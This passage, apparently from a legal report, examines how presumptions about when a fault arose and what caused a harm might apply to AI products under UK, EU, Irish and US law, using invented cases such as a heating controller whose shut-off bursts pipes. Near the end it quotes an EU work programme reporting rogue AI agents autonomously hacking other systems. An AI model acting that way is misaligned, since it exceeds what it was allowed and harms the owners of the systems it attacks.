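The biggest gap here is h1. Manufacturers do not normally recall a product because one customer dropped it, so recall records leave out many failures with later causes. The records show roughly when some problems surfaced, but not the share of all failures at a given age that came from original faults, which the formula requires.

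### When the world changes around the model

A frozen model can also become less accurate because the world around it changes, which developers call drift. Windecker and colleagues write that a hospital's patients may change over time, for example in age or in how common a disease is among them, or the hospital may replace or update the scanner that supplies the images. They argue that AI devices therefore need continuous monitoring, but they did not measure how quickly accuracy falls.

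An AI model that does poorly in a new setting can seem to have drifted even if its performance hasn't changed over time. A March 2025 review in the journal Healthcare, reported by Healthcare Brew, found that AI programs with strong results before sale frequently do worse in varied real-world settings. A model that suits one hospital's patients may make errors at another from the first day. This could produce a cluster of early failures even though every copy of the model is the same, because the buyers whose circumstances suit it least would have trouble first. An early failure in AI may therefore reflect a poor match between the model and its setting.

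Ren and colleagues found something similar in the reports behind the recalls, where problems with how people used the device were the most common kind and affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices. They suggest that such problems may arise when a device's setting differs from the original one. The mismatch looks like an original fault if the manufacturer sold the device for the new setting, but like misuse if the hospital ignored a clear restriction.

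Drift raises h1, the rate of failures from later causes, much as wear does for a kettle. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a frozen model's original faults cause failures at a steady 0.5% a month. Later causes start at 0.1% a month, and drift adds 0.05 percentage points each month. The chance that a failure came from an original fault is then 83% at delivery, 56% at six months, 42% at a year and 28% at two years. Without drift, it would stay at 83%. A time limit can therefore make sense even for a frozen model if its surroundings change.

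Whether a failure after drift counts as an original fault is partly a legal question. Satisfactory quality includes durability, so a buyer can expect a heating controller to cope with a colder winter than the last one, but could hardly complain that it cannot run a type of boiler invented after the sale. Between these cases, a court would have to decide how much change a reasonable person would have expected, at the time of sale, the product to handle.

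### Six months, one year or two for AI

The case for exactly six months is weak for AI. The recall studies cannot establish the right period, but they give no reason to think that most original faults appear within six months. For products whose inputs depend on the weather, a year has the practical advantage of giving every buyer a full winter and summer to discover a fault, whenever they bought the product.

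A two-year period would suit a frozen model in a stable setting even better, because rare faults would have more time to appear and few failures would have later causes. The same period would be harder to justify where the setting changes quickly, such as in a hospital that often replaces its scanners, because those changes would cause more of the late failures.

A legislator could instead set the limit by use, as car makers do with mileage limits on warranties. That would treat the household whose controller makes 20 decisions a day more like the one whose controller makes 200. But while a car's owner can read the odometer, the developer may hold the only logs that show how many decisions a model has made.

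## When the period would start for an AI system that keeps changing

A presumption needs a starting date as well as a length. For a kettle, the obvious date is the day the shop hands it over, because the product is finished by then. The date is harder to set for the heating controller, because its developer may have released the model long before the household bought the controller and may have kept changing the model after the sale.

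### Five possible starting dates

Suppose the developer first released the controller on 1 March and the household received its unit on 1 September. The developer then replaced the model with a new version on 1 November and sent a small security update on 10 January. The table shows whether a six-month presumption would cover a shut-off on 20 January, in the fifth month after delivery, or on 10 March, in the seventh.

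| Start of the period | End of the period | Shut-off on 20 January | Shut-off on 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release, 1 March | 31 August | Not covered | Not covered |
| Delivery to the household, 1 September | End of February | Covered | Not covered |
| New model version, 1 November | 30 April | Covered | Covered |
| Latest update, 10 January | 9 July | Covered | Covered |
| The harmful output itself | Six months after the output | Covered | Covered |

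Starting the period at first release makes some sense for a model that doesn't change, since somebody will probably run into its faults soon after launch. But this household's six months would have ended the day before its controller arrived. Starting the period at delivery avoids that problem, and the household can prove the date with a receipt. For an online product, the period would start on the day each user first gets access.

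If the period started with each model version, it would cover both failures, but a customer who bought a controller on 20 April would have less than two weeks left. A legislator could solve this by using the later of the two dates. Defining a version is harder. A developer can change how a product behaves without retraining the model, for example by rewriting its standing instructions or adjusting its output filters, and may not give the result a new version number. Treating every update as a new version would avoid arguments about the definition, but the developer may hold the only full record of its updates.

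If the period started with the harmful output, it would cover every failure that somebody noticed promptly, however old the product was. It would exclude only people who discovered the harm late, such as a taxpayer who found in October an error that their software had made in January. The period would therefore act as a deadline for noticing harm and would not help establish when the fault arose.

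The starting date also determines what the court presumes. If the period starts on delivery, the court presumes that the fault existed on 1 September, and the defendant can defeat the presumption by proving that the November version introduced the fault. If the period started on 1 November, the court would presume that the new version was faulty when the developer sent it, so the same proof would be no defence.

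### The EU rule for continuous supply

EU consumer law avoids this choice for digital products that a trader keeps supplying. Article 11 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers contracts for digital content and digital services. If the contract is for a single supply, such as a download, or a series of separate ones, the trader is liable for faults that exist at the time of supply. If it is for continuous supply over a period, the trader is liable for any lack of conformity that "occurs or becomes apparent" during that period. So in a two-year subscription, the trader is as liable for a fault that an update introduces in the tenth month as for one present on the first day.

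Article 12, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 12 Burden of proof* (2019), also distinguishes between single and continuous supply when assigning the burden of proof. For a single supply, the trader must prove that the content conformed at the time of supply if the fault appears within a year. For continuous supply, the trader bears the burden for as long as the contract provides for supply. A recital in the version published by the Council of the European Union bars member states from adopting different rules on reversing the burden.

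Section 22 of Ireland's Consumer Rights Act 2022 has both a fixed period and a continuous one for goods. Subsection (1) contains a 12-month presumption with the same two exceptions as the UK rule. Under subsection (3), a consumer who relies on it has to prove only that the goods do not conform and that this became apparent within the 12 months, much as the Court of Justice held in *Faber*. Subsection (2) applies to goods with digital elements, such as the controller, if the contract provides for a continuous supply of digital content "for a period specified in the sales contract". If a lack of conformity becomes apparent during that period, the trader must prove that the digital content conformed.

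Suppose the household lived in Cork and its contract included three years of the model's online service. A shut-off in the seventh month would fall within both rules. By the twentieth month, the 12-month presumption would have ended, so the household would have to prove that a sticking relay was faulty at delivery. The retailer would still bear the burden of proof for the model. A household that could not tell whether the relay or the model had turned off the heating might not know which rule applied. If the contract did not specify a period, subsection (2) would not apply.

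Ireland's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* also applies a similar 12-month rule to digital content sold on its own, including content provided in a series of separate supplies. A developer that sold a new version of an app each year would probably start a new 12-month period with each sale.

The continuous-supply rule is less clear about how much the consumer must prove. For a single supply, the consumer must prove that the product is faulty now, and the trader must then prove that it was not faulty at the start. Under continuous supply, these two times are the same. If the consumer first had to prove a lack of conformity during the contract, the trader would have almost nothing left to disprove. So the rule makes more sense if the consumer only has to show an apparent problem, such as the shut-off, and the trader must then prove that the software conformed. Section 22 fits this reading, because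 subsection (3) sets out what the consumer must prove only for the 12-month presumption. A trader could reply that the phrase "a lack of conformity which becomes apparent" implies that the consumer has already proved one.

If the wider reading is right, the rule covers whether a fault existed, not only when it arose. That would help the household where its UK claim is weakest. Unlike the UK rule, section 22 does not list particular remedies, so an Irish buyer could argue that it applies to damages.

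### No equivalent in the UK

The presumption in section 42 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* lasts six months from supply, even if the customer has paid for a three-year subscription. Section 40 comes closest to covering later changes, because it requires digital content to still meet the quality terms after an update. However, according to the Act's official notes, the consumer has to prove that the content is faulty and must sue within six years of the day the trader first supplied it.

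A UK subscriber whose chatbot gets worse after an update in the eighth month therefore has a right to satisfactory quality but no presumption to help prove a breach. If an update ruined the product in its seventh year, it would be too late for the subscriber to bring any claim under section 40, even though the fault did not exist until then.

### Product liability after an update

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or 2024 Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, that they place on the market from 9 December 2026. As under the UK's 1987 Act, a manufacturer generally has a defence if it proves that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. But it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an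 update needed for safety, as long as this was within its control.

Control here includes supplying an update, consenting to someone else's update, or simply being able to supply one. A developer that could still send updates to the controller would therefore gain nothing by proving that the November version introduced the defect. The household would not need a presumption about timing, because the date of the defect would no longer matter. The household would still have to prove that the controller was defective and that the defect caused the damage, although the directive's own presumptions would help in some cases.

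Courts can also judge a product by standards that emerge while the manufacturer still controls it, because they consider when it left the manufacturer's control as well as when it went on sale. A manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but courts consider the state of knowledge throughout the period of control.

Under the recitals in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing security update if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it. A court can also reduce compensation if the injured person carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

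UK law currently judges whether a product was defective when it was supplied. In its terms of reference, the Law Commission raised the concern that defects in products such as AI may emerge later and leave people with no claim. It now provisionally proposes to treat a download as a supply and to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. If an update counted as a separate supply, a developer could hardly argue that a fault in the update arose too late.

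### Restarting the long-stop

Product liability claims also have a final cut-off, the long-stop, which is ten years in both the UK and the EU. It is much harsher than the end of a presumption because it bars any new claim, whereas a buyer whose presumption has expired can still try to prove theirs.

In the EU, the ten years normally run from when the product was placed on the market, which means its first supply there. This suits a boxed controller better than a model that all customers use on the same servers, where the date could be either the launch or each customer's first access. Under the 2024 directive, a new ten years starts after a substantial modification. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they do not, the modification must meet two conditions:

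- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the level of risk.

An update that let the heating controller shut off the gas supply might restart the ten-year period. A routine security update would not, since under the recitals smaller updates leave the period unchanged. Because the rule is tied to the initial risk assessment, developers who covered a wide range of later changes in that assessment might never trigger a restart.

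The Law Commission provisionally proposes a similar restart for the UK after a producer substantially modifies a product. It also proposes a 25-year long-stop for latent harm, as the EU directive already provides for personal injuries that are slow to emerge. This could help a patient who developed cancer 15 years after AI software miscalculated a radiation dose. It would not help a household if an old, hidden fault in its controller caused a flood in the controller's eleventh year, because the harm itself would be immediate.

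In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the solicitors Lunt and Samuel (2026) address the usual objections to a longer period, including faded memories, missing documents and higher insurance premiums. They argue that modern record-keeping and product tracking make old claims manageable. For AI, that depends on whether the developer has kept the old model and its logs. If it has, an expert can test a 20-year-old model more reliably than a 20-year-old kettle, because the model's weights do not deteriorate.

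### Should each update restart the presumption?

If every update restarted a six-month presumption, a developer that released one each month would never reach the end of it, although the six-year limit and the long-stop would still apply. The stronger objection is that if a security update leaves the frost settings unchanged, it provides no evidence of when a fault in them arose, so it is a poor reason to restart the period for the whole controller.

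Such a rule might also discourage useful updates, because each one would put the burden of proof on the developer for another six months. This effect seems strongest for optional improvements, since a developer that leaves a known danger unfixed already risks a negligence claim. EU law partly avoids the problem by treating small updates separately. A recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, refers to "minor security or functionality updates" that are not substantial modifications (text reproduced by the compliance company Prighter). According to the 2024 directive's recitals, supplying an update does not in itself show that the previous version was defective.

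But a small update can cause serious damage. Suppose the developer sent its security update on 5 March instead of 10 January, and a mistake in it caused the shut-off on 10 March. A presumption that ran only from delivery would have expired at the end of February, so the household would have to prove a fault that was five days old. Restarting the period only after a substantial modification would not help the household, because the update was minor.

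A better rule would place the burden of proof for software faults on the developer for as long as it could change the software, and for a fixed period afterwards. Releasing a security update would then not extend the developer's burden, and the rule would cover a harmful update whenever it was released. The rule should not cover relays and sensors, which wear out however often the developer updates the model. Its main drawback is that a developer could shorten its exposure by ending support early, so the law might need to set a minimum support period.

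### Changes by users and deployers

Sometimes someone other than the developer changes the model. Suppose a property company fine-tunes the heating model, training it further on data from the company's own buildings, and then installs it in 500 flats. Under the 2024 directive, a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. A presumption against the property company should therefore start when it puts its own version into use, not when the developer released the original.

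If the developer offers fine-tuning through its own platform, it has probably consented to the change, so the modified model stays within the developer's control and the developer remains liable. This is less certain if the company downloads the model under a licence that allows any modification, because a court might not treat the licence as consent.

A business that modifies a product has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. This defence works well for a van with a new engine and old brakes. Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, so the property company might be unable to show that any part of the model was unaffected, although it could still use the defence if the defect was in a relay.

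A household that changes its settings does not become a manufacturer, because it is not supplying or using the product commercially. But some products change themselves, such as a controller that adjusts its model every night to suit the household's habits. According to the recitals, a substantial modification through continuous learning takes effect when it "is actually made". That date may be impossible to identify if the model changes slightly each night and no single change is substantial. The recitals do make the manufacturer responsible for harmful behaviour that it designed the product to be able to develop. For such a product, a court could more easily establish when the developer lost the ability to change the software than when the product became a different one.

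## Existing laws that presume the cause of an injury

A presumption like the six-month rule, whatever its length and starting date, does not help anyone prove that a fault caused an injury or damaged property. Some laws do presume the cause, including those for a US vaccine injury programme and for damage from coal mining in the UK. Both presumptions depend on conditions that few AI harms meet.

### The US Vaccine Injury Table

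In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove some US manufacturers out of the market and led the others to raise prices. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research group KFF, Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. An injured person files a petition against the US health secretary, not the manufacturer, and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Court officers called special masters decide the petitions.

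The petitioner must show that the vaccine caused the injury. The simpler way to do this is to use the Vaccine Injury Table, a list in federal regulations that covers 16 types of vaccine and 14 injuries. If the Table lists the injury for that vaccine, and the first symptom appeared within the stated time, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause.

The time windows in eCFR's *Vaccine injury table*, the official online text, vary widely. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, must begin within four hours. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, must begin between 3 and 42 days after a flu vaccine. Nerve symptoms that start the day after the vaccine are too early to fall within the Table, whereas the six-month rule has no minimum period.

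Short windows make sense because people also fall ill for other reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that an illness affects one person in a million in any six weeks, and that a vaccine causes two more cases per million, all within six weeks of the dose. The vaccine would account for two-thirds of the cases in a six-week window but only about a fifth of those in a one-year window. The timing formula for product faults works the same way.

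The Table's definitions exclude many other causes before the presumption applies. For a shoulder injury from an injection, the pain must start within 48 hours and affect only the vaccinated shoulder. The presumption also does not apply if an earlier shoulder problem or another condition would explain the symptoms.

For some injuries, a laboratory test can replace the time window. If someone with a weakened immune system develops measles after vaccination and a test identifies the vaccine strain, the Table sets no time limit. If the test identifies a different strain, the illness is not a Table injury. A 12-month window applies only if nobody tested the strain or the result was inconclusive.

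Once the presumption applies, the government can defeat it by proving that something unrelated to the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury or significantly aggravated it. Saying that the cause is unknown is not enough, because the regulations treat a condition with no known cause as a Table injury if it meets the Table's definition. The garage in *Faber* faced a similar burden.

### Vaccine claims outside the Table

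A petitioner whose injury is not on the Table, or whose symptoms began at the wrong time, can still try to prove that the vaccine was the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) sets out three requirements, known as the *Althen* factors after the case that established them:

- a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury
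- a logical chain of events that leads from the vaccination to the injury
- a close relationship in time between the two.

Timing still counts as evidence, but it is no longer enough without a medical explanation. A person whose Guillain-Barré syndrome begins on day 45 cannot rely on the presumption, much like a buyer whose kettle fails in the seventh month.

### Claims and awards

People had filed about 30,100 petitions under the programme by 1 August 2026. *Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the health department agency that administers the programme, lists 13,310 compensated petitions and 13,360 dismissals. The programme has paid about $5.6 billion. Petitioners have done better recently, with a success rate of about 85% for the 1,713 petitions decided between mid-June 2024 and the end of November 2025 (Pearlman, *Report from the Department of Justice*, 2025).

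These figures do not show how much the presumption helps, because they combine Table claims with other claims. Special masters and judges also decide few of the successful cases on the evidence. Of the 11,050 compensated petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 59% ended in a settlement, 36% in a government concession and only 5% in a contested decision. In a settlement, the government does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. The presumption may still influence the outcome, since both sides know who would have to prove what at a hearing. The Congressional Research Service notes that settlements are particularly common for Table injuries. Petitions still take two to three years on average.

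A 75-cent tax on each dose pays for the awards. The fund held $4.66 billion at the end of September 2025, according to KFF. In return, manufacturers get substantial protection from lawsuits. An injured person generally cannot sue for more than $1,000 without first going through the programme, and anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue over the same injury.

### Disputes over the list in 2025 and 2026

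The health secretary can add or remove injuries and change the time windows, after review by an expert commission and a public comment period. The original Table, reproduced on govinfo, allowed 24 hours for anaphylaxis, compared with four now. Shoulder injuries joined the list in 2017. A rule published in January 2021 removed them, but the government later rescinded it. HRSA says that conditions are on the Table for "both scientific and policy reasons".

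In 2025 the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused the programme of corruption and promised to overhaul it. He has argued that it should cover autism, although no credible evidence links autism to vaccines and the programme rejected the link after a long review. In January 2026 his department dismissed half of the expert commission, as The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026) reports. A petition then asked him to add hundreds of injuries to the Table. Legal scholars responded in George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) that the petition's evidence did not come close to justifying the change. The Table in force in August 2026 did not include autism.

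A separate programme covers COVID-19 vaccines, but it has no injury table for them. By March 2026 it had decided 6,827 COVID-19 vaccine claims and found only 95 eligible for compensation. The missing table is probably not the only reason so few claims succeeded, because the programme also requires stronger proof and has no judges or hearings. According to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, the department planned to propose a table in November 2026.

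### Why the EU court rejected a fixed list

In *N.W. v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the Court of Justice considered how far a court could rely on similar evidence without a statutory table. A Frenchman had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccine, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. He and his family sued the manufacturer under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which required them to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two.

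The French courts disagreed about the evidence. According to an adviser's opinion to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the family won in the first court. The appeal court in Versailles then accepted a presumption of causation but found too little evidence of a defect. France's highest civil court overturned that decision, and the case eventually reached the Court of Justice.

The Court held that a judge could rely on "serious, specific and consistent evidence" to find both a defect and a causal link. The press release, *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), gives three examples: the illness began soon after the vaccination, neither the patient nor his family had a history of it, and a significant number of other people had reported the same disease after the vaccine. The judge must still decide whether such evidence is strong enough in each case.

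The Court rejected a rule under which a predetermined set of facts would always prove causation. A judge would have to accept the causal link even if the evidence was weak. This would in effect move the burden of proof to the manufacturer, although the directive put it on the injured person. The Court also rejected a rule that accepted only proof from medical research. According to Freshfields' *ECJ grapples with causative principles in the pharmaceutical context*, such a rule would make claims too difficult, because nobody could win while the research remained inconclusive.

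The US Table is the kind of automatic rule the Court rejected. Congress could adopt it because no higher law put the burden of proof on the petitioner, whereas national courts in the EU had to follow the directive, which put that burden on the claimant. The judgment is therefore not an argument against fixed presumptions in general, and the EU legislature has since included some in its 2024 directive.

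The UK's 1987 Act implements the 1985 directive, so the judgment should still guide most UK courts, as *Faber* does. The household with the burst pipes could point out that its pipes had survived earlier winters, that they burst within hours of the shut-off, and that other owners had reported similar shut-offs. A judge could infer a defect and a causal link from these facts but would not have to. The reports from other owners would probably matter most, because they suggest a problem with the product rather than one house. The developer may be the only party that has them.

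### Damage from coal mining

Section 40(2) of the *Coal Mining Subsidence Act 1991* presumes, with no time limit, that mining caused the damage if the type of damage and the surrounding facts "indicate that the damage may be subsidence damage". The Corporation must then prove that mining did not cause it. A 2018 tribunal decision on BAILII quotes the subsection in the same words.

The Corporation was British Coal, which then ran most of the country's mines. The National Archives' *Langley & Ors v Coal Authority* explains that the Coal Authority replaced it under the Coal Industry Act 1994. The authority must repair or pay for subsidence damage, which is damage to land or buildings caused when lawful coal mining removes support for the ground. Because the definition covers lawful mining, the owner does not have to prove that the mining was careless.

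The word "may" sets a low threshold, which an owner could arguably meet without showing that mining was the most likely cause of a crack. The authority would then have to show that mining did not cause it, for example by proving that tree roots or poor foundations did.

A time limit would make little sense here, because old mine workings can damage a house long after mining stops. Estates Gazette reports a dispute over a house in Leicestershire under a 1957 Act that had a similar rule. The house was built in about 1910, the owner claimed in 1982, and the earliest record of mining in the area dated from between 1806 and 1833. The parties disagreed over whether evidence of other causes was enough to meet the Coal Board's burden of proof. The age of the mine did not matter in itself, because the location and the pattern of damage could still suggest that mining was the cause.

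### Would these rules work for AI?

The vaccine programme and the Coal Act presume the cause of the harm and, unlike the 1987 Act, do not require the claimant to prove a defect. In the heating case, the logs already show that the controller turned off the heating, so a presumption of causation would help the household little. The household would benefit much more if it also no longer had to prove a defect, but the developer would then be liable even if the controller had correctly shut off the heating because of a gas leak.

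When causation is the main difficulty, three conditions help make a presumption accurate and workable: the harm is recognisable, it follows a known time pattern, and one party is clearly responsible. The table applies these conditions to four invented cases.

| AI harm | Can people tell it from harm with other causes? | Does it follow at a predictable time? | Does one business control the system? |
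|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi hits a parked car | Yes, if records show that the software was driving | Yes, at once | Usually |
| A controller turns off the heating and pipes burst | Partly, because pipes also freeze for other reasons | Yes, within hours or days in hard frost | No |
| Software misses a tumour on a scan | No, because radiologists also miss tumours | No, the harm may take years to appear | No |
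| A chatbot gives bad investment advice | Rarely, because investors also lose money on good advice | No | Usually, but the user decides whether to act |

The taxi case meets all three conditions, but the taxi's records may already prove the cause. The patient with the missed tumour most needs help proving the cause, because the cancer might have spread even after a correct reading. But a presumption would also be wrong most often in such cases. Legislators could not fix this by choosing a better time window, since untreated cancer spreads over the same months whether or not the software made an error.

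A time window is easier to set for AI systems that act on physical things, because they can log the time of each command, much as a vaccination record gives the date of injection. For example, a law could presume that if an AI system shut off the heating in freezing weather, this caused any pipe burst in the next 48 hours. The window would start at the harmful command rather than at delivery, so it would help to prove causation but not that the fault was present at delivery.

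Who is responsible for harm depends partly on how the law is written. Vaccine petitioners always claim against the health secretary, and the 1994 Act sets rules on who is responsible for subsidence, including when more than one person is. A legislator could likewise make one business responsible for an AI product. Otherwise, the household might have to decide whether to claim against the developer, the retailer or the sensor maker before it knew which was to blame.

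The vaccine fund makes mistakes easier to tolerate, because a wrong award costs each buyer very little and does not fall on one manufacturer. The tax can be low because successful claims are rare, at about two per million doses. A £1 levy on each heating controller would cover a £12,000 flood only if no more than one controller in 12,000 caused one. If one in 1,000 did, the levy would have to be £12. Nobody has comparable figures for most AI products, and a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a dose, since one answer might be a recipe and the next medical advice.

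A list of AI injuries would also need frequent revision. The Vaccine Injury Table last had a major update in 2017, while an AI product can change several times a year. The general wording of the Coal Act avoids this problem, but the word "may" would cover too much in a law about AI. Coal mining can only cause damage near a mine, while AI could soon be a possible cause of almost any accident involving a modern car, boiler or hospital. A similar rule for AI should apply only if the claimant can show that the system acted shortly before the harm and in a way that could have caused it.

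## The withdrawn EU proposal to presume causation

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) proposed a presumption of causation specifically for AI, but it never became law. The presumption was narrower than the rules on vaccines and mining, because the person harmed would still have had to prove most of the case. The proposal covered claims that depend on the defendant's fault, meaning carelessness or intent rather than a flaw in a product. The nearest UK equivalent is negligence. The proposal would not have affected contract claims against retailers or strict product liability.

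### What courts would have presumed

If a plumber leaves a valve open and the house floods, the damage follows directly from the mistake, but when an AI developer is careless, the system's output comes between the mistake and the damage. The person harmed has to show that the carelessness led to the output and that the output caused the damage. The Commission worried mainly about the first link, because there may be no sign of why an opaque system produced its output.

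Under certain conditions, Article 4 would have required courts to presume that link. It also covered an AI system's failure to produce an output, such as a missing frost warning. The table applies Article 4 to the burst pipes, assuming that the developer had neglected its cold-weather tests.

| What the claim needs | In the heating case | Who would have had to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant was at fault | The developer did not test the model properly in freezing weather | The claimant, unless the defendant disobeyed a court order about evidence |
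| The fault led to the AI's output | The poor testing led the model to shut off the heating | Nobody at first, because the court would presume it, but the defendant could disprove it |
| The output caused the damage | The shut-off made the pipes burst | The claimant |

Someone who proved only that an AI system had injured them could not have relied on the proposal's "presumption of causality". That phrase, the proposal's best known, suggests something much broader. EUbusiness fairly summarised the proposal as meaning that victims would no longer struggle to explain in detail how a specific fault had caused their harm, but a reader could easily mistake this to mean that courts would presume that the developer had caused the harm.

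Unlike the six-month rule, Article 4 had no time limit and did not help show when a problem arose. Careless testing two years before the harm counted the same as a careless update the day before.

The Commission stressed that it was not reversing the burden of proof, a step it feared might hamper innovation. Businesses had warned against a complete shift during consultation. However, the defendant would have borne the burden of proof on the one link that the court presumed.

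### Disclosure and presumed fault

Article 3 was the only provision that gave claimants a way to avoid proving fault, and it applied only to high-risk AI systems. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, this category covers sensitive uses such as hiring, and AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products. The Act requires developers of these systems to keep documents and logs, but the Commission noted that it gives injured people no right to see them.

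Under Article 3, someone considering a claim would first have asked the developer or deployer for the evidence. If it refused, they could have asked a court to order disclosure, if they had enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The court could have ordered only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have had to consider trade secrets. A claimant could also have asked the court to order the preservation of evidence. In a case about high-risk AI, such an order could have prevented the loss of evidence that Faber suffered when the scrapyard disposed of her car.

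If a defendant had disobeyed either kind of order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. Refusing the claimant's first request, before any court order, would not have triggered it.

A developer could therefore have avoided the presumption of fault by handing over its records. The claimant would then have had to find evidence of carelessness in them, probably with an expert's help.

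### When the presumption of causation applied

Article 4 set three conditions:

- The claimant had proved, or the court had presumed under Article 3, that the defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the AI's output or its failure to produce one.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or the failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

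According to the recitals, a breach probably influenced the output if, for example, a company let an AI system operate outside its permitted area and the damage happened there. A failure to file a document with a regulator probably did not influence it.

For developers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted. A developer was in breach if it used training or test data of inadequate quality, did not make the system transparent enough, or designed it so that people could not oversee it effectively. Inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity also counted, as did failing to correct or withdraw a non-compliant system immediately. A deployer could be at fault if, for example, it ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data.

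For high-risk systems, the presumption applied unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other AI, it applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant did not have to explain how the AI worked or why that made proof difficult.

The proposal was more lenient toward private individuals. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Someone who just used an AI product at home as intended would not have faced the presumption.

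A defendant could rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The presumption would have helped claimants more in some countries than in others, because the proposal left the standard of proof to national law. Suppose a judge thinks it 40% likely that poor testing led to the shut-off, and accepts this as "reasonably likely". In Ireland, where civil courts use the balance of probabilities, the developer could rebut the presumption, since the poor testing was probably not to blame. A German court generally has to be convinced of a fact, so the claimant would lose there without the presumption. The presumption would reverse that result, because a 60% likelihood that the poor testing was not to blame would not convince the court either. In countries like Ireland, the presumption would mainly have helped claimants when the evidence was evenly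 balanced or there was almost none.

### The burst pipes in Cork

Suppose the pipes had burst in Cork, the directive had become Irish law, and the neighbour had sued the developer. A home heating controller is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 3 would not have applied. The neighbour would have had to rely on ordinary Irish court procedure to get the developer's test records.

If a former employee revealed that the developer had skipped its planned tests in freezing weather, the neighbour could probably show a breach of a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage. A court might well find it reasonably likely that the missing tests had influenced the shut-off. Because the log does not record the model's reason, the neighbour could also argue that proving this link was excessively difficult. The court would then presume the link. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving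 that a properly tested model would have reacted the same way to the same sensor reading.

Without the former employee, the neighbour would have a log of the shut-off and a damaged flat, but no evidence of carelessness. Fault is the hardest part of the neighbour's claim in the UK, and Article 4 would not have helped to prove it in Cork. The neighbour would still have had to answer the argument that badly insulated pipes would have burst anyway.

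The result could have been different if the controller had been classified as high-risk. It might have been, for example, if it also served as a safety component of a gas boiler. The neighbour could then have asked the court to order disclosure of the test records. If the developer disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached its duty on accuracy, and could have presumed that this breach led to the shut-off.

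### Did it do too little for claimants?

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who wanted more liability for AI. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone supported the proposal's aims but found "severe loopholes" in it. She warned that claimants might be unable to show their claims were plausible before seeing the evidence. She also thought the term "excessive difficulty" was too vague to produce consistent results across the EU, and that the proposal left open basic questions such as what fault means in an AI accident.

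Frattone also criticised a recital that excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that AI does not make causation harder to prove in such cases, but people often follow AI advice without examining it closely. A patient whose radiologist relied on software that missed a tumour might have got no help from the directive. Frattone suggested that courts could have narrowed the exclusion by drawing on *Schufa*, a Court of Justice ruling on credit scoring, and treating a decision that AI had substantially shaped as more than a human assessment.

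Two studies for the European Parliament went further than the proposal. The first, in September 2024, recommended covering general-purpose AI and other software, and discussed combining fault-based with strict liability, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal. The second, in July 2025, concluded that neither the proposal nor the new product liability directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

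The Commission had expected demands for strict liability, which Parliament had requested for operators of high-risk AI in 2020. It chose to start with presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and to review the law five years after the deadline for member states to implement it. It argued that AI products capable of endangering the general public were not yet widely available. That argument has weakened since 2022. The *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among the events of the past year.

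### Did it duplicate other laws or burden developers?

Opponents argued that the EU already had enough law on the subject. In May 2025, Parliament's Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Commissioner Jozef Síkela pointed out in a debate that the AI Act and the 2024 Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

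This criticism is largely right for the household with the burst pipes. The household could sue the manufacturer under the 2024 directive without proving carelessness, so it would have had little reason to use Article 4.

The overlap is smaller for other kinds of harm. As the Verfassungsblog article explains, the 2024 directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but excludes purely financial loss and damage to commercial property. If a fully automated hiring system wrongly rejected an applicant, the directive would not cover the lost salary. The withdrawn proposal covered claims by businesses and individuals for any type of damage that national law compensates. It also covered careless deployers, who are not normally liable as manufacturers.

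The AI Act does not fill this gap, because its main purpose is to prevent harm. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP who helped negotiate the act, told Tech Policy Press that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

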